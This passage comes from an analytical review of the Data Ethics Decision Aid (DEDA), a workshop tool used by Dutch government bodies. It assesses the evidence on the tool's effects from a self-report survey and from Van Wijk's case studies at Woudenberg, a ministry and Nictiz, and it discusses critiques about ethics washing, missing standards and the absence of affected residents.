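- Evaluating: I have an informed opinion on data ethics and can advise others.

Ratings rose on all five statements, with the largest increases on the first and last. The article gives no average scores, effect size or significance test, so readers can't tell how much the typical participant's ratings changed.

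People who rated their knowledge low at the start gained the most. This may mean that DEDA helps beginners most, but someone who already totally agrees with a statement cannot give a higher rating afterward. People who give an unusually low answer once also tend to give a more typical one the next time, even if they have learned nothing.

The researchers report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.787, which they call acceptable. Alpha measures how strongly the answers to different statements are related. If the answers to each statement vary about equally, alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between them. With five statements, an alpha of 0.787 implies an average correlation of about 0.42, so people who rated themselves highly on one statement tended to do so on the others. This supports treating the five answers as one scale, but it does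 not show whether the ratings were accurate or whether anyone's projects became more ethical. Alpha could still be high if every participant were equally overconfident about all five statements.

The survey had no comparison group and no follow-up. A Utrecht Data School researcher led every workshop and opened it with a presentation on data and ethics, so the presentation alone might explain part of the rise. The increase on the last statement is also ambiguous, because someone who feels able to advise others after one afternoon may have learned a lot or become overconfident.

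Franzke and colleagues acknowledge that the answers are entirely self-reported. They also say that they know DEDA mostly as its developers and moderators, and don't know whether other people get similar results. *Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025) places the survey among studies that look only at the immediate results of using a tool once. The developers still conclude that they have shown DEDA to increase ethical awareness, but the survey shows only that participants felt more knowledgeable by the end of the day.

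### Van Wijk's three cases

*Gezocht* (Van Wijk, 2019), a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, examined what DEDA contributed at three organisations. Van Wijk interviewed three people at the municipality of Woudenberg, one at the Ministry of General Affairs and four at Nictiz, the Dutch expertise centre for digital healthcare. He also read project documents and observed a separate workshop for the municipality of The Hague. He judged DEDA's contribution on ten indicators covering the principles behind a project, how an organisation accounts for its actions, and oversight.

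Woudenberg wanted to use payment arrears to find residents with debt problems early and offer them help. After the DEDA session, the team decided to begin with a pilot that used arrears data only from the housing association and health insurers, and to evaluate it after six months. Participants also discussed what officials visiting about arrears should do if they notice other problems in the home. They concluded that residents must always be free to refuse help.

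The Ministry of General Affairs was considering using tracking cookies on Rijksoverheid.nl, the central government's website, to tailor information to visitors. In the session, some participants thought the plan acceptable with good agreements and safeguards, while others found it disproportionate and wanted a different solution. Van Wijk considers this a useful result because the decision-makers could now see both positions.

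The session at Nictiz went less smoothly. It concerned MedMij, a set of rules for exchanging health data, meant to let people see their own records in one place. Some participants did not know the case well, and one interviewee complained that a group without a clear definition of its project could spend two hours on the first two points. The interviewees still valued the discussions, which they felt went further than checking legal compliance.

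In all three cases, interviewees particularly valued the mix of participants. Van Wijk's study can't show whether a well-chaired meeting of the same people would have done as much without the poster. But the Woudenberg interviewees said that such a broad group hardly ever met for other projects, so DEDA at least gave them an occasion to meet.

On five of the ten indicators, van Wijk found no contribution from DEDA in any of the cases. It did not help the organisations carry out their plans, monitor their own work, correct it when it departed from the plan, set up oversight or arrange regular evaluation. He recommended adding evaluation and operational matters to the tool, and making it clearer that the tool is meant for use before a project starts. Franzke and colleagues say they took his suggestions into account. Version 4.0 includes questions on evaluation, but the answers are only a plan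 that somebody has to carry out long after the workshop.

Van Wijk's study was only partly independent of DEDA's developers. He was not one of them, but Utrecht Data School helped him find the cases, and he included only organisations whose workshops it had led. He could not observe any project before its DEDA session, so he asked interviewees to compare the project with similar ones from memory. Some no longer remembered the session well.

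Van Wijk's scoring was also generous. Woudenberg planned to use no algorithm and was considering a spreadsheet, yet he gave DEDA a "direct positive" score for the ethics of algorithms because he counted any way of interpreting data under that heading. The ministry's scores depend on a single interview. He required interviewees to have attended the workshop, but one of the three from Woudenberg was its information security officer, whom the project team brought in only after the session.

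In the thesis's closing reflection, van Wijk writes that while looking for cases he found many organisations had done little with DEDA after their workshop. Those that had used it on a project of their own were very hard to persuade to take part. The three organisations he studied were therefore probably more committed than most, and his remark may be a better guide to DEDA's usual effect than the scores.

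### No common standard

DEDA's questions come without answers. According to Franzke and colleagues, the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, raised concerns about the nature of these questions in a white paper on ethics guidelines. The developers reply that broad, open questions are a good way to start a discussion, citing their survey and years of experience with the tool. The survey is inconclusive, since a group can feel better informed and still make a poor decision.

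The developers themselves point out that two teams may resolve similar cases differently. Such differences are easier to defend between municipalities than within one. If two cities have different rules on whether residents can opt out of a debt-prediction model, voters in each can hold their own council responsible, but when two departments of the same city differ, the reason may just be that different officials attended the sessions. Franzke and colleagues hope that lessons from individual cases will later inform best practices and regulation. But the workshop has no step in which a group compares its decisions with earlier ones, so the organisation would have to keep records and make the comparisons itself.

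Officials often lack a standard even for technical decisions. In *Paper vs. practice*, Fest, Wieringa and Wagner (2022) studied how data professionals at Dutch municipalities and the national police use legal and ethical frameworks. One police employee said that data scientists "generally just kind of make up" what level of accuracy is acceptable. A municipal team joked about its "Lisa standard", named after a supervisor, by which work was good enough if she understood it and agreed. DEDA would improve on this by making such a team discuss its error rates with colleagues from other fields, but the group would still have to decide what error rate is acceptable.

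The critics are right that DEDA doesn't supply a standard, but it is less clear that it should. Someone has to decide how many unnecessary visits a city may make to find one household in trouble. That is a political question, and the authority to answer it belongs to the city council rather than a university research group. A DEDA session would probably work better if the council had already set some limits.

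### Ethics washing

Critics use the term ethics washing for a display of ethical concern that makes a project look responsible without changing it. Worth and colleagues summarise two related complaints, that frameworks in general make ethics look like a series of boxes to tick and that they often fail to make users consider whether a project should take place at all. The second complaint does not fit DEDA, since a group has to state the conditions under which its project can or cannot proceed. The first is harder to dismiss, because some participants merely relabelled their project a pilot after the compulsory sessions.

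Woudenberg also turned its project into a pilot, but it made real changes in doing so. The team limited the data and scheduled an evaluation, and interviewees accepted that the result might lead them to stop. Outsiders need details like these to tell a real precaution from a new label, and DEDA does not require anyone to publish them.

Interviewees in Woudenberg also valued DEDA because it helped them justify the project. One said the municipality could explain the project well, but would be strategic about what to tell residents and what to leave out. Giving reasons is part of being accountable, but a team could also use a DEDA session to prepare better arguments for a bad project.

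Neither Franzke and colleagues nor van Wijk describes an organisation that used DEDA only to appear ethical. However, they did not set out to look for one, and such an organisation would have little reason to give a researcher access. Several people van Wijk approached did not want it known that their organisation was planning this kind of project. DEDA's design does not prevent ethics washing, but these studies can't show how common it is.

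### Responsibility without power

Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, analysed 27 AI ethics toolkits selected from 57 candidates. DEDA was not in the sample. Technology companies had produced or helped to produce 16 of the 27. Most of the toolkits focused on technical work, even when their documentation also described fairness as a social problem. Their designers tended to assume that a data scientist or a team could change a system by reflecting on it or talking about it. The toolkits offered little help to an employee whose manager disagreed or whose deadline left no time, and only one included resources for workplace organising.

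DEDA is much less technical than most of these toolkits, and it brings together people from several departments. But it also relies on discussion to bring about change. Its developers try to address this by inviting someone with a mandate and making clear who is responsible for the project. A Nictiz interviewee thought this essential, and told van Wijk that without a mandate the group would be no more than a club of enthusiasts.

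Worth and colleagues found a similar problem with the Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas, the poster that most resembles DEDA. They interviewed 22 people who had used it, seven of whom worked at the institute. Interviewees used the canvas to assess projects, to teach colleagues about data ethics and as a starting point for wider governance. It helped people with different views of data talk to each other, much as DEDA did in van Wijk's cases. But limited guidance and organisational barriers left individuals with much of the responsibility for getting results. Most of the interviewees were champions of the canvas in middle or senior positions, so ordinary employees probably find it even harder to get results.

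Fest and colleagues found, however, that data professionals have considerable discretion over design. One small municipality asked its data team for a dashboard about a single disadvantaged neighbourhood. The team built one for the whole municipality instead, because it feared that councillors would use the figures out of context for political ends. A DEDA session could prompt changes like this even if none of the participants can cancel the project.

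The criticism applies more strongly to decisions above the team's level, such as whether the project should exist or who should pay for better data, because action points on these matters need management's support. Wong and colleagues would keep toolkits, but suggest that they help practitioners argue for time and resources with the leadership. In DEDA, a simple way to do this would be to have a senior manager respond in writing to each action point that the team can't carry out.

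### The people affected

Many of the toolkits that Wong and colleagues studied call for involving people outside the organisation but give little guidance on how to find or work with them. When the toolkits do include outsiders, they usually have them supply or receive information, without any power to shape the design.

There is direct evidence of the same gap in DEDA. Interviewees at Nictiz noticed that the patient was missing from the session. One told van Wijk that healthcare organisations increasingly develop services with patients, and that patients should be involved from the beginning. The interviewee suspected that DEDA leaves this open because municipalities do not normally invite residents to join a project team. Fest and colleagues found that municipalities consider participation very important but struggle to organise it. A municipal adviser on digital ethics told them that officials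 talked about it a lot without knowing how to do it.

DEDA's defenders could reply that civil servants are often good at imagining how residents will react. Woudenberg's sensible rule that anyone may refuse help came from doing this. But officials may find it harder to judge whether a resident with debts would feel free to turn away someone from the municipality who is already at the door, and people who have been in that position could tell them.

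For DEDA, this criticism is better supported than the charge of ethics washing, because users raised it themselves. Adding one resident to a table of officials would only partly solve the problem, since that person would have to speak for everyone affected while following a discussion about pseudonyms and error rates. It might work better to talk with several residents separately before the session, and the group could then bring the residents' concerns to the poster.

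### Frameworks and daily work

Fest and colleagues based their study on 24 interviews and 97 sets of field notes. Police staff gave 21 of the interviews, while the findings on 25 municipalities come mostly from meetings and informal conversations. Most of the data professionals knew that ethical frameworks existed and approved of having rules, but they did not regularly use the frameworks, which they found too abstract. One municipal employee said that when a lawyer names a principle, the data scientist wants to know whether to go left or right.

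The researchers did not test DEDA. They mention it as one of several tools municipalities use to try to put principles into practice, so their criticism of abstract frameworks is partly an argument for tools like DEDA. Their own experience also supports its format. When they tried to sort their data with a ten-point ethical framework, they interpreted the points differently and needed long discussions to agree.

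But they found that people avoid tools that take too long. A municipal data protection officer praised the VNG's questionnaire for privacy assessments, but said that an hour was enough and that they would not use it. DEDA takes three to four times as long, although a facilitated group discussion may be easier to get through than a form.

Some projects may never reach a DEDA session because nobody thinks they qualify. Fest and colleagues met officials who used the word "algorithm" only for complex systems and overlooked simpler ones. At Nictiz, participants first thought DEDA was about big data, but discovered during the session that its questions were just as relevant to small datasets.

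The remaining difficulty is when to use DEDA. Fest and colleagues criticise the habit of trying to settle every dilemma at the start of a project and then avoiding the subject, but Van Wijk recommended using DEDA at the start because a team can still change its plans then. Both have a point, since the facts and values behind the first answers may change. Franzke and colleagues warn that a self-learning algorithm may change so much that it no longer meets the criteria of its original assessment, and that a model reflecting one council's political values may need revision after an election. A full session early on and a shorter one after the system has been running for a while would address both concerns, provided the team schedules the second during the first.
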